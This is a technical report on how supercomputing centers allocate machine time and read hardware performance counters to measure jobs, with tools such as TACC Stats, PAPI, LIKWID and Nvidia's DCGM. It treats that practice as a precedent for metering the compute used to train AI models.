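# Counter-based job monitoring at supercomputing centers as a precedent for metering compute

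## What supercomputing centers measure when a job runs

A supercomputer is a large group of servers, joined by a fast network, that many researchers share. Its processors contain registers that count events, such as completed instructions. In counter-based job monitoring, a computing center reads these registers while users' programs run and matches the readings to the programs that produced them. Centers mostly do this to find programs that use the machine inefficiently and to learn what their users run before buying the next machine.

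Some rules on AI apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Checking whether a model exceeded that number requires measuring operations on big machines that may have many users. Supercomputing centers have done something close to this for about thirty years, so their experience is useful to anyone planning to design a meter for AI chips.

### From allocation to debit

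A research project starts by applying for an allocation, which is the amount of machine time it may use. One well-documented example is Ranger, which the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin ran from February 2008 to February 2013. Any researcher at a US institution could apply for time on it. According to UT News' *Ranger Supercomputer Gets Processor Boost* (2008), the proposal had to describe the research, explain why it needed such a powerful system and show that the team could use one. A separate 5% of the machine went to Texas universities. *Ranger* (2008), by the center's director, Boisseau, lists two types of allocation for them. Research allocations lasted a year and provided up to 500,000 CPU hours (a CPU hour is one processor core for one hour), and startup allocations provided up to 50,000 hours for people still learning the system.

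Once the project has its allocation, a user writes a script with the commands to run and submits it to a queue. Each run is called a job. A program called the scheduler decides which job goes next and reserves a set of nodes for it. A node is one server, with its processors, memory and any GPUs. Each node on Ranger had 16 processor cores, and the machine's specifications list no GPUs. Each GPU node on Perlmutter, the current machine at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, has one processor and four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Ranger used a scheduler called Grid Engine, while Perlmutter uses Slurm, an open-source program that each site configures differently (NERSC 2024).

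Jobs on these machines often get whole nodes. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Perlmutter, even a user who asks for one GPU gets all four on the node. This wastes some hardware but makes measurement much easier, because the job and a little system software cause everything the node's counters register while the job runs. If two jobs shared a node, it would be harder to tell which one caused the readings.

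When the job ends, the center deducts its usage from the project's allocation. The usual unit is the node-hour, which is one node reserved for one hour, whatever the program does with it. In NERSC's example, a job that runs on 500 nodes for an hour and a half uses 750 node-hours. Centers then multiply by fixed factors, such as those for priority or node type, and often call the resulting unit a service unit. TACC's *Job Accounting (Allocations)* defines one service unit, before any such factor, as one node used for one hour. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) counts cores or GPUs instead of nodes. A project that has used up its time at NERSC can still submit jobs, but only to a free queue with the lowest priority.

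### Two records of the same job

All of this bookkeeping depends on the scheduler's record, which lists the job's number, user, project, nodes, and start and end times. That record is enough to calculate node-hours.

Node-hours are a poor guide to what happened inside the nodes. Suppose two jobs each hold ten nodes for five hours. The first does arithmetic on all ten the whole time. In the second, a mistake in the user's script makes the program run on one node while nine sit idle. The scheduler records 50 node-hours for each job, and both projects are charged the same amount. Under NERSC's *Resource Usage Policies*, a job that receives 100 nodes and runs on one is charged for 100.

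A center needs the counter record to tell the two jobs apart. A hardware performance counter is a processor register that counts one kind of event. *Measuring FLOPS Using Hardware Performance Counter Technologies on LC systems* (Ahn, 2008), a guide for users at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the counters on the quad-core AMD Opteron, the type of processor in Ranger. It has four 48-bit counters, each with a second register where software sets the event to count, so a center can follow only a few kinds of event at a time. On Ranger, TACC chose floating-point operations, memory accesses, data arriving in the cache and traffic between the processors of a node (Browne, DeLeon and colleagues, *Enabling Comprehensive Data-Driven System Management for Large Computational Facilities*, 2013).

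A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. Ahn writes FLOPS for the rate, while others use the same letters for the plural of FLOP. A job's achieved rate is the number of FLOP it performed divided by the time it took. For example, a job that performs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in one hour achieves 10¹² FLOP/s, or one TFLOP/s.

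Which operations count as "performed" depends on the event being counted, because modern processors start some work before it is known to be needed and discard the result if it isn't. A retired instruction has completed and taken effect, while the processor may discard an issued instruction or issue it again. The Opteron has events of both kinds, and Ahn warns that the event for dispatched operations includes work that never completes, so its count can be too high.

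The numbers that centers collect from GPUs are often not counts. Perlmutter's monitoring system records pipe activity, which is the fraction of cycles in which a given arithmetic unit (a "pipe") of the GPU was active. It has separate readings for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and for the tensor units that do matrix multiplication. Cankur and colleagues estimate the achieved rate by multiplying this fraction by the unit's peak rate. If a unit can do 10 TFLOP/s and was active in a quarter of the cycles, the estimate is 2.5 TFLOP/s. The estimate is accurate to the extent that the unit does as much work as it can in each active cycle. The 32-bit reading also includes some work that isn't floating-point, because the same pipe handles integers.

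"GPU utilization", the figure most GPU users know, is much further from a count. It is the fraction of time in which at least one program routine, however small, was running on the GPU. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a paper on monitoring a university GPU cluster, points out that a job using just one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors can show up as 100% utilization.

A chip that looks busy may also be waiting for data. A job is memory-bound if it is limited by how fast data moves rather than how fast the chip does arithmetic. The standard test compares the number of FLOP the job performs per byte moved to or from memory with the hardware's ratio of maximum FLOP/s to maximum bytes per second. If the job's ratio is lower, memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Even a well-written job can be memory-bound, because some calculations need a lot of data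 for each arithmetic operation. This is one reason a low achieved rate doesn't by itself show that a user did anything wrong.

To work out how many operations a particular job performed, a center has to link counter readings to jobs. Perlmutter's counter data include the time, the node, the GPU and the reading, but no job number, while Slurm's data list the jobs but contain no counter readings. Cankur and colleagues therefore had to match the two by assigning each reading to the job that held that node at that moment. TACC's software on Ranger wrote the job number into the data from the start. Ordinary system monitoring usually has no link to jobs and leaves out the hardware counters, according to Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues (2017) in *LIKWID Monitoring Stack*. It can therefore show that a node is healthy, but not whose job is running on it.

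### Peak, worked out for Ranger

Achieved rates mean little without something to hold them against, and the usual yardstick is peak: the FLOP/s that the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. For a machine without GPUs the formula is

peak = nodes × cores per node × clock rate × FLOP per cycle

Ranger had 3,936 nodes with 16 cores each, which makes 62,976 cores. From July 2008 they ran at 2.3 GHz, or 2.3 billion cycles per second. With 4 FLOP per cycle for each core, this gives

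3,936 × 16 × 2.3 × 10⁹ × 4 ≈ 5.79 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 579 TFLOP/s

The 4 in the formula needs checking because the sources seem to disagree about it. Ahn writes that the quad-core Opteron can perform two double-precision (64-bit) operations per cycle in its SSE pipeline, which runs instructions that handle several numbers at once. Using 2 instead of 4 would halve Ranger's peak. But Boisseau lists four operations per cycle and mentions "dual pipelines", so Ahn is probably counting one pipeline and TACC both.

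The published peaks support this. Before the upgrade, Ranger's cores ran at 2.0 GHz, and Boisseau gave the machine's peak as 504 TFLOP/s, which matches the formula with a factor of 4. *Ranger*, the upgraded machine's entry in the TOP500 ranking of the fastest supercomputers, lists a theoretical peak of 579.38 TFLOP/s, and again only a factor of 4 gives that figure. NERSC used the same factor for Franklin, a Cray with 2.3 GHz quad-core Opterons, on the condition that the program uses the SSE instructions. A program that processes its numbers one at a time can't reach the peak, however busy it keeps the processor.

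Peak performance also depends on the precision of the numbers. One SSE instruction can operate on two double-precision numbers or four single-precision ones, so the same hardware has a higher peak in single precision. A GPU with separate units for several formats has a separate peak for each, so anyone who quotes a percentage of peak has to say which peak they mean.

Peak performance is calculated without running a program. Ranger reached 433.20 TFLOP/s on the TOP500 benchmark, which solves a large system of linear equations, so Browne and colleagues seem to have made a slip in calling its peak of 579 TFLOP/s "benchmarked" performance.

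### System-wide monitoring since the Cray X-MP

Supercomputing centers began monitoring whole workloads to learn how well their users' programs suited the hardware. That purpose has changed little, even though the machines are very different now.

Early supercomputers had monitors built into their custom processors. In *The characterization of two scientific workloads using the CRAY X-MP performance monitor*, Williams, Myers and Koskela (1990) used one to collect data on weekend production runs for several months at each of two sites. They wanted to describe the workloads as a whole, whereas a programmer would normally have looked at a single code.

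In the 1990s, the processors in ordinary workstations, and in larger machines built from them, gained counters that software could read. NASA's NAS facility at the Ames Research Center in California had one such machine, an IBM SP2 with 144 nodes. IBM didn't distribute software to read its counters. Jussi Maki, at the Center for Scientific Computing in Finland, wrote some in 1995. Bill Saphir installed it at NAS with IBM's approval and extended it to cover individual jobs as well as the whole system. *Measurement of a Scientific Workload using the IBM Hardware Performance Monitor* (Bergeron, 1998) dates the monitoring to 1995–1996, although the data it plots run from July 1996 to March 1997. NAS wanted to see how its workload, mostly simulations of air flowing around aircraft, used the different parts of the processor.

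By the early 2000s, several large centers were developing ways to monitor individual jobs. *NWPerf* (Mooney, Schmidt and colleagues, 2004) describes a system for a 1,954-processor Linux cluster at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. The system had to gather performance data from the whole cluster while disturbing users' programs as little as possible, a concern that recurs in nearly every later project.

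NCAR monitored jobs to help its users. *System-level monitoring of floating-point performance to improve effective system utilization* (Del Vento, Engel and colleagues, 2011) describes how the center continually read the floating-point counters of the 3,840 batch-computing cores of Bluefire, its supercomputer at the time. Staff identified jobs that performed poorly and then worked with the users who had submitted them.

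Browne and colleagues analyzed data on 521,010 jobs run on TACC's Ranger from June 2011 to January 2013. They meant the resulting reports for a broader audience of users, programmers, support staff, administrators, managers and funding agencies. In 2014, Evans, Barth and colleagues reported in *Comprehensive Resource Use Monitoring for HPC Systems with TACC Stats* that a newer version of the software had been collecting data on all jobs on two other TACC machines, Lonestar and Stampede, since September 2013. The main use was again to find jobs whose owners could benefit from expert help. Most smaller academic centers had no such monitoring and lacked the staff to check jobs by hand, so in 2017 Röhl and colleagues offered a set of tools for them.

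The latest work is on GPUs. Cankur and colleagues used readings taken every ten seconds from every GPU node of Perlmutter in March 2025 to profile 75,703 jobs, partly to help users tune their programs and partly to inform the design of future machines. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* applies the same kind of monitoring to a university cluster, with a system designed to run for months across hundreds of GPUs and to find capacity that the standard utilization figure does not show.

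## Reading floating-point counts on one node with PAPI, LIKWID and TACC Stats

Every monitoring system in this history, from the Cray X-MP to Perlmutter, starts with software reading a few registers on one node. PAPI, LIKWID and TACC Stats all read the same kind of register on ordinary processors. PAPI is a library that programmers call from their own code, LIKWID is a set of command-line tools, and TACC Stats is the monitor that TACC runs on its machines. They differ in who starts the measurement and who has to know the details of the chip.

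### Programming a counter

To count the floating-point instructions that one processor core completes during a job, a center first finds the event in the manufacturer's list. Intel publishes a list for each processor model, including the recent Xeon 6. Each event has a numeric code and a mask that selects a variant. On Intel's server chips, hexadecimal code C7 stands for completed floating-point arithmetic instructions, and the mask specifies the precision and vector width.

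Software writes the code and the mask to the control register for one of the core's counters and sets a bit there to switch the counter on. The hardware then adds to the counter whenever the event occurs, without pausing the job. The software reads the counter when the job starts and again when it ends, and subtracts the first reading from the second. To get a total for the node, it does this on every core and adds up the results.

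The subtraction gives the wrong count if the counter has overflowed between readings. A 48-bit counter like Ranger's restarts from zero after 2⁴⁸ events, or about 281 trillion. A Ranger core working at its peak of 9.2 billion FLOP per second would reach that count in about eight and a half hours, if the counter registered every operation. Software can correct for one restart by adding 2⁴⁸ to the difference, but it can't distinguish one restart from two. Evans and colleagues calculated that none of the counters TACC Stats supports can restart twice in the ten minutes between its readings.

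Even on processors much newer than Ranger's, each core has few counters. The Xeon 6 has eight programmable ones, plus fixed counters that always count the same thing, such as completed instructions. On some earlier Intel server chips, the eight programmable counters become four per thread when each core runs two threads at once. Counting double-precision arithmetic takes all four, one for instructions on single numbers and one for each of three vector widths, which leaves none for memory traffic. Software can use multiplexing, which swaps events in and out during the run and scales up the results. The count is then an estimate, based on the assumption that the program behaved the same way while the counter was counting other events.

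Access to the registers is a separate problem. Linux presents them as a file for each core, and Evans and colleagues note that registers in the same group also control debugging and the tracing of running programs. Someone who could write to the file could therefore do much more than count, so Linux normally reserves it for administrators. LIKWID gives ordinary users access through a small helper program, the access daemon, which reads and writes the registers for them. According to the project's page, RRZE-HPC's *likwid*, an administrator has to install the daemon. PAPI normally uses the Linux kernel's interface for counters and leaves the registers to the kernel. Access is less of a problem for TACC Stats, because the center installs it as part of the system.

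### From instructions to FLOP

A completed instruction can stand for one FLOP or for many. A 128-bit vector instruction works on two double-precision numbers, a 256-bit instruction on four and a 512-bit instruction on eight. Intel's events count instructions, so software has to multiply each reading by the number of elements:

FLOP = 1 × scalar + 2 × 128-bit + 4 × 256-bit + 8 × 512-bit

"Scalar" means an instruction on a single number. Suppose the four counters on a core rise by 2, 1, 3 and 0.5 billion in 10 seconds:

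| Double-precision instructions | Rise in the counter | FLOP per count | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 2 billion | 1 | 2 billion |
| 128-bit | 1 billion | 2 | 2 billion |
| 256-bit | 3 billion | 4 | 12 billion |
| 512-bit | 0.5 billion | 8 | 4 billion |
| Total | 6.5 billion | | 20 billion |

The core performed 20 billion FLOP in 10 seconds, so its achieved rate was 2 GFLOP/s. Treating the raw total of 6.5 billion as FLOP would understate the work by a factor of about three.

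A fused multiply-add instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it performs two FLOP per element. Intel's counters go up by 2 each time one completes, so the formula already includes both operations, and adding another factor of 2 would double-count them. A 512-bit fused multiply-add contributes 2 × 8 = 16 FLOP. If all 3 billion counts for 256-bit instructions in the example came from fused multiply-adds, the core executed only 1.5 billion of them, but the result is still 12 billion FLOP.

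For single precision the weights are 1, 4, 8 and 16, because twice as many numbers fit into each vector. A full breakdown of a program that mixes precisions would need eight counters. Some Intel events save counters by combining variants with the same weight, such as 128-bit single precision and 256-bit double precision, at four FLOP each. The FLOP total stays correct, but the split between precisions is lost.

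Intel's definition also specifies which operations count as FLOPs. They include additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, square roots, and instructions that pick the larger or smaller of two numbers. A division counts the same as an addition, although it takes the hardware longer. A researcher who counts operations from the equations might well leave out the comparisons and get a lower figure than the counter, though neither figure would be wrong.

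AMD's Zen 4 processors have a counter event that records FLOP directly, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two, according to Tribblix's manual page *AMD_F19H_ZEN4_EVENTS(3CPC)*. In a test reported in CentOS's *papi zen.patch*, a change to PAPI for the older Zen 2, one 256-bit addition raised the count by 4 in double precision and by 8 in single precision. AMD's count therefore needs no weights, and applying Intel's weights would inflate it by up to a factor of eight.

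On Zen 4, the direct count can rise by as much as 64 in one cycle, but an ordinary counter can add at most 15. The processor therefore has to join two neighboring counters, a feature AMD calls MergeEvent. Linux has supported this feature since version 5.6, and according to the patch, readings on an older kernel may be useless. The test also shows that the total combines single- and double-precision work, so a center that wants to compare it with peak has to find out some other way which precision the job used.

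### What each tool takes off the user's hands

*PAPI*, from the University of Tennessee's Innovative Computing Laboratory, describes the Performance Application Programming Interface (PAPI) as a consistent way to use counters throughout a computer, from processors and GPUs to memory and the network. PAPI's main benefit to programmers is a common set of event names, called presets. A preset name, such as "double-precision operations", stays the same on every processor, while the manufacturer's native events behind it change. *PAPI Performance Application Programming Interface*, a page for users at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), reports over 100 presets.

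PAPI translates presets into native events using a table with a section for each processor family, which also marks whether a preset needs a calculation. On recent Intel server chips, the preset for double-precision operations is derived from four native events, which PAPI weights by 1, 2, 4 and 8. On Zen 2, PAPI can take the floating-point total from AMD's own FLOP event. The same preset can count different operations on different chips. In a part of the table that AlmaLinux reprints, the preset for square roots on an AMD chip points to native events for division, probably because AMD counts the two together.

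PAPI has two interfaces for programmers. The simple interface has eight functions, which start, stop and read preset events on the processor. The low-level interface also accepts native events and lets programmers combine events into sets, as long as the hardware has enough counters for them. Many people use PAPI without knowing it, because performance-analysis tools such as TAU and Vampir call it. Jagode, Danalis and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements of PAPI for the exascale generation*, consider this its most valuable role.

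Jagode announced the latest version of PAPI, 7.2.0, in June 2025 (*Announcing PAPI 7.2.0 Release*). PAPI works with CPUs including Intel, AMD and Arm designs, and with GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The new version added another way to read AMD's GPUs and the first presets for hardware other than CPUs, starting with events from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Support for new processors tends to reach PAPI in stages, because PAPI takes its lists of native events from another library, libpfm4. PAPI's release notes show that version 7.0.1, in March 2023, added Zen 4 support through libpfm4. The Zen 4 presets, which are PAPI's portable event names, came with version 7.1, according to openSUSE's package history. The change log in libpfm4's *perf_examples* now also lists AMD's Zen 5 and Intel's Granite Rapids. A center with a new machine may therefore be able to read native events before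 the presets work.

LIKWID ("Like I Knew What I'm Doing"), from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany, supplies both the events to count and the formulas that turn the counts into usable figures. These come in ready-made performance groups for the processor in use. The user names a group in a LIKWID command placed before the command that normally starts the program.

RRZE-HPC's page gives an example in which LIKWID measures a command that only prints the computer's name. The group used measures traffic between two levels of cache, the small fast memories next to the core, and occupies three fixed and three programmable counters. The core completed 321,342 instructions in 450,498 cycles, from which LIKWID calculates 1.40 cycles per instruction. LIKWID also counts 6,670 blocks of data arriving from the larger cache. At 64 bytes per block, that is about 427,000 bytes,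 which LIKWID divides by the running time to get a bandwidth. The groups for floating-point work apply the weights for vector instructions in the same way, so a user can get a figure in MFLOP/s without consulting Intel's manual.

LIKWID's project page lists Intel processors from the Pentium M to Emerald Rapids, AMD processors from the K8 to Zen 4, several Arm designs, IBM's POWER chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The page is slightly behind the releases. Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center's *New LIKWID version 5.4.0* (2024) lists new support for Intel's Granite Rapids and Nvidia's Grace processor, among others, and the center's *New LIKWID version 5.5.0* (2025) lists new support for Zen 5. The current version is from August 2026. The first item in the center's *New LIKWID release 5.5.2* (2026) is a set of fixes for floating-point counting on AMD's Zen processors, so even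 an experienced team is evidently still correcting this count on widely used chips.

The scheduler starts the TACC Stats monitor, a 400-kilobyte program, with each job, so users have no command to type. TACC Stats also has no portable event names for programmers. The monitor first checks the processor's manufacturer and model. If it supports that model, it writes the model's event codes to the control registers and takes the first reading. Otherwise it leaves the counters alone, so TACC can install the same program on nodes with different processors. To add a new type of device, a programmer writes one file with four routines.

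The choice of events depends on the chip. Ranger's four events included memory accesses and data arriving in the cache. On the Intel processors of TACC's Lonestar4, hits in the first-level cache replaced those two.

After a job starts, TACC Stats only reads the counters. Browne and colleagues explain that writing the event codes again could override measurements that a user had started in the meantime, for example with PAPI. TACC Stats ignores any counter that a user has changed. On Ranger, its four events filled all four of the Opteron's counters, so a user who wanted to measure anything on a core had to displace at least one event. If that event was the FLOP count, the center presumably had no usable FLOP count for the rest of the job. Letting users take over counters was sensible at a center that wanted them to tune their programs, but it would not work for a meter that users have reasons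 to avoid.

### Measuring inside the program or from outside

A programmer who calls PAPI inside a program can count the floating-point operations in one part of it, such as the main loop, and leave out the reading of input files. LIKWID allows the same with markers in the code. This is the better method for improving a program because it shows where the operations happen. The programmer also knows what the code should compute and can notice an implausible count.

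But somebody has to change the code, and a growing share of scientific computing uses programs that the users didn't write. Users can avoid changing the code by putting LIKWID's command in front of the program, but they still have to decide to do it. Users with badly configured jobs often don't know there is anything to measure. Evans and colleagues describe a user who regularly requested seven nodes but ran the program on only one. TACC Stats flagged the job because it automatically covers every node of every job, and the user stopped submitting such jobs after TACC got in touch.

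Node totals measured from outside a job don't show what the user intended. Some users deliberately leave half the cores idle so that each of the others has more memory. TACC therefore uses a separate tool, Lariat, to find out how many cores a job was supposed to use, and skips some of its tests when that number isn't available.

Röhl and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their system collects counter readings on each node from outside the program, and also accepts figures that the program sends, such as the temperature and pressure in a molecular simulation. They also wrote small libraries that the system can load with a program to report some of its activity without changing its code. For a count that determines a bill or a legal duty, the readings collected from outside would have to be enough on their own, because the user controls everything the program reports.

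### Activity instead of counts on Nvidia GPUs

Perlmutter's readings of pipe activity come from Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a tool for monitoring GPUs across a data center. Cankur and colleagues also use a DCGM field that gives the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory. DCGM has another field for the multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the pipes, but it is a poor measure of arithmetic because it counts a multiprocessor as active even when its work is only waiting for memory.

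The peak in the estimate, activity times peak, comes from Nvidia's specification, which gives 9.7 TFLOP/s for ordinary double-precision arithmetic on an A100. If the 64-bit pipe was active in 20% of cycles, the estimate is

0.20 × 9.7 TFLOP/s = 1.94 TFLOP/s

Over an hour, this comes to 1.94 × 10¹² × 3,600, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Cankur and colleagues estimate memory bandwidth the same way, from memory activity and peak bandwidth.

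The specified peak assumes that every instruction is a fused multiply-add and that the GPU runs at its top clock rate, and a job may not meet either assumption. The A100 has 108 multiprocessors with 32 double-precision units each and a top clock rate of 1.41 GHz. Multiplying these gives 4.9 trillion per second, and the peak is twice that because a fused multiply-add counts as two operations. A program that only adds can keep the pipe active in every cycle but perform only half the estimated FLOP. Activity is a fraction of elapsed cycles, so it doesn't reflect a lower clock rate. If the GPU runs at 80% of its top clock rate to save power, an estimate based on the specified peak is 25% too high.

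Activity on the tensor pipe, which performs most of the arithmetic in training large AI models, is harder to convert into a count of floating-point operations because the pipe handles several number formats with very different peaks. On the A100, Nvidia specifies 312 TFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix multiplication and 19.5 TFLOP/s for 64-bit. The tensor field in the Perlmutter data doesn't separate the formats, so a reading of 25% could mean 78 TFLOP/s or less than 5. A center that doesn't know the format can still assume the fastest floating-point one and treat the result as an upper limit. The errors from fused multiply-add and the clock also make the estimate too high, so activity times peak is more trustworthy as an upper limit than as a count.

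Counting is possible on GPUs. Jagode and colleagues report that PAPI can read floating-point events for various data types on AMD's GPUs and gives developers access to Nvidia's more detailed profiling counters. On AMD's GPUs, PAPI has two modes. In sampling mode, software can read the counters at any time. In intercept mode, PAPI gives a separate result for each routine after it finishes, and AMD's software stops routines from overlapping so that each event is attributed to the right one. Intercept mode suits a developer studying one program, but it can slow down a job that relies on the overlap. A center that monitors everyone's jobs would therefore want the sampling mode.

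## Collecting the counts for every job on the machine

A job on seven nodes produces seven sets of counter readings, and the same nodes run other jobs before and after it. To get a total for one job, a center has to combine the readings taken on that job's nodes while it was running. It has to do this for thousands of jobs without noticeably slowing them down. Evans and colleagues describe how TACC Stats handled each step in 2014 on Stampede, one of TACC's machines.

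### One job through TACC Stats

The job in the previous section that reserved seven nodes but used only one ran on Stampede for roughly 40 hours in April 2014. Just before each job on Stampede started, the scheduler ran a preparatory script, the prolog, which started the TACC Stats monitor. The monitor set up the counters on each node and took a first reading, which took about a second in total. Then cron, the standard Unix program for running commands at fixed times, started the monitor again every ten minutes. When the job ended, the scheduler's closing script, the epilog, took one last reading. Every job therefore had at least two readings, even if it lasted only a minute.

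Each node wrote its readings to its own text file and labeled every entry with the time and the job number. *tacc_stats* (Hammond, 2011), the notes for the original version on Ranger, gives an example from job 1981063. One line has the time and the job number, followed by a line for each core with the values of its four counters, then lines for the network, memory and other parts of the node. The top of the file lists the width of each counter so that later software can correct for overflow. The monitor never resets the counters, so only the differences between readings are meaningful.

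Every 24 hours, each node started a new file and moved the old one to a central location. There, a program called pickler sorted the entries by job, node, device and time to make one record per job. The nodes' timestamps didn't always match, because cron can start a little late on a busy node. Pickler chose the node with the median number of readings and changed each timestamp from the other nodes to the nearest one from that node. This can shift a reading's time slightly, but it doesn't change the count.

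TACC then ran four tests on the records every night:

| Test | What it flags |
|---|---|
| Idle | A node that did almost nothing for most of the job |
| High cycles per instruction | An average above 1.0 (the average on Stampede was about 0.6) |
| Imbalance | Cores that did very different amounts of work: the standard deviation across cores, divided by the mean and averaged over time, is above 1.0 |
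| Catastrophe | A sudden jump or drop in activity, for example because a node failed |

The seven-node job failed the idle test. Its one active node took 0.54 cycles per instruction, which is better than the machine's average, while the other six took between 2.6 and 2.8. The average over all seven was 2.41. The program was fine, but the user had reserved six nodes too many, which over 40 hours comes to about 240 node-hours. A consultant who saw only the job's average would have suspected a very inefficient program and might have spent days trying to speed it up.

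These tests mostly use cycles, instructions and loads from the cache. The floating-point counts on Stampede's processors were unreliable and gave only a rough guide, but TACC didn't need them to find a job with idle nodes.

Collecting the counts took little time or storage. Each reading took about half a second, so a reading every ten minutes took up 0.083% of the time, consistent with Evans and colleagues' estimate of less than 0.1%. For the 40-hour job, this comes to about two minutes on each node. On Ranger, the readings took up 0.5 MB per node per day, according to Browne and colleagues. For the whole machine, that was 60 GB a month, or 20 GB after compression. Stampede's assembled job records took up about 2.5 GB a day.

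### Why two readings can be enough

A counter that keeps a running total gives the same total however often it is read, so one reading every ten minutes is enough, even for a processor that completes billions of instructions per second.

Suppose a core does no arithmetic for nine minutes and then performs 9 billion FLOP per second for one minute. If software reads the counter at the beginning and end of the ten minutes, the difference is 540 billion, which is all the work the core did. The average rate is 0.9 GFLOP/s, but the two readings don't show when the work happened.

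Now suppose the software can read only the current rate. If it takes a reading during the nine quiet minutes, it records zero. If it takes one during the busy minute and applies that rate to the whole interval, it records 5.4 trillion FLOP, ten times too many. More frequent readings reduce the average error, but a short burst can still fall between two readings.

The running total is correct only if nobody resets the counter or switches it to another event between readings, and if it overflows no more than once in that time. Under those conditions, one reading in the prolog and one in the epilog are enough to total a job's operations. Readings in between are useful mainly for finding out what went wrong and when.

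Some quantities, such as memory in use, are amounts at a given moment and have no running total. The highest memory use that TACC Stats reports for a job is therefore the highest value in any reading, and the job may have briefly used more between readings.

In *Analyzing Performance Properties Collected by the PerSyst Scalable HPC Monitoring Tool*, Brayford, Bernau and colleagues (2020) ran a particle-physics program for four hours on 128 cores of SuperMUC, then the supercomputer of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich. PerSyst, LRZ's monitoring system, took one measurement every ten minutes, which gave them 25 data points. The floating-point rate varied from one point to the next because the program alternates between heavy arithmetic and exchanging data between nodes. The paper's values for cycles per instruction are averages over five seconds. If PerSyst measured the floating-point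 rate in the same way, the 25 points cover about two minutes of the four-hour job. That is enough to see what kind of program it is, but a total calculated from those points would depend on which phases they happened to fall in.

Perlmutter's monitoring collects both kinds of data. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) notes that the counters on the network cards only go up, so it uses the change between readings. The GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used since the driver was last loaded, but their readings for arithmetic are the activity fractions described earlier. A fraction that covers the full ten seconds since the previous reading is as complete as a running total, while one that covers only the last second misses nine-tenths of the job. Anyone who wants to turn activity into a count of operations has to check how much time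 each fraction covers before dealing with formats and clock rates.

### From TACC Stats to HPCPerfStats

The weak point of the original design was that the monitor on Ranger kept its file in the node's memory. A node that crashed before the nightly transfer could lose up to a day of readings, including those of jobs that had finished normally hours before. Hammond warns users to expect missing files for this reason.

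In later versions, a daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background) replaced the repeated starts by cron. It sends each reading over the machine's administrative network to a central server. There, a program called RabbitMQ queues the readings until other software processes them and loads the results into a database. If a node crashes, the center loses only the data since that node's last reading. But the center now has to keep a server running around the clock, whereas before it only had to copy some files at night.

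TACC has since renamed the software HPCPerfStats, but most of these changes came before the new name. Harrell, Li and colleagues already describe the daemon, the queue and the database in their instructions for a late version of TACC Stats. According to TACC's guide, *HPCPerfStats*, the renamed package adds server software in ready-made containers and a tool that sends Slurm's job records directly to the database. Centers previously had to produce a file of job records for each day.

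The daemon now usually takes a reading every five minutes, and still takes one at the start and end of every job. When it takes one reading per second, it uses about 3% of one core, which suggests that each reading takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with half a second in 2014. At one reading every five minutes, it would use about 0.01% of one core. TACC's *HPCPerf Stats*, the center's page about the project, lists the software as running on all TACC systems, two machines in San Diego and one at Louisiana State University.

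### What other centers chose

Other centers have solved the same problem differently. Perlmutter uses the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), in which small programs on the nodes read the counters at fixed intervals and other programs, called aggregators, fetch and store the readings. XDMoD, a reporting system for supercomputing centers, has a module called SUPReMM that turns node readings into job summaries. The module originally brought TACC Stats data into XDMoD, but XDMoD's guide now recommends two general-purpose monitoring programs, Performance Co-Pilot and Prometheus, for collecting the readings.

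| System | Usual interval | How a reading gets its job | Where the readings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACC Stats, 2014 | 10 minutes | The monitor writes the job number | A file on the node, moved daily |
| HPCPerfStats | 5 minutes | The daemon writes the job number | A central server, immediately |
| LDMS on Perlmutter | 10 seconds | Analysts match node and time later | Aggregators, then storage |
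| XDMoD with SUPReMM | 30 seconds | Software matches node and time later | Central files or a database |
| PerSyst on SuperMUC | 10 minutes | PerSyst groups the cores of each job | Summaries in a central database |

**Interval.** Short intervals between readings show how a job's behavior changes over time, which Brayford and colleagues wanted to use to recognize programs. Short intervals matter most for short jobs, and half of the runs of the particle-physics program on SuperMUC took 95 seconds or less. Brayford and colleagues found that many short jobs left no data in PerSyst, and they concluded that they would need a measurement at least every 30 seconds. For a simple total, one reading at the start of the job and one at the end would have been enough, even for a 95-second run.

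The drawback of collecting counts for every job is the amount of data. SuperMUC had about 140,000 cores, and PerSyst collected 40 measurements from each, so one round came to about 23 MiB. One round per second would have produced 1.96 TB a day, and LRZ wanted to keep the data for the whole life of the machine. One round every ten minutes produces between 3 and 4 GB a day. On LRZ's next machine, SuperMUC-NG, the interval is two minutes, according to LRZ's *HPC Report*. On Perlmutter, where the interval is ten seconds, a one-hour job on a single node with four GPUs produces 1,440 readings per counter. If all 7,168 GPUs are busy, each counter adds about 62 million readings a day.

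PerSyst, built by Guillen, Hesse and Brehm, also saves space by storing quantiles instead of a value for every core. Quantiles, such as the median, are values that split a sorted list into equal parts. They are good for showing whether a job's cores behave alike, but they aren't enough to calculate an exact sum. Suppose a job has ten cores, and the system stores only the lowest rate (1 GFLOP/s), the median (1 GFLOP/s) and the highest (5 GFLOP/s). If one core runs at 5 and nine run at 1, the total is 14 GFLOP/s. If four run at 5 and six at 1, the stored values are the same but the total is 26. Storing more quantiles narrows the range of possible totals. This imprecision hardly matters for finding bottlenecks, but a center that wanted to add up operations would have to store the sum as well.

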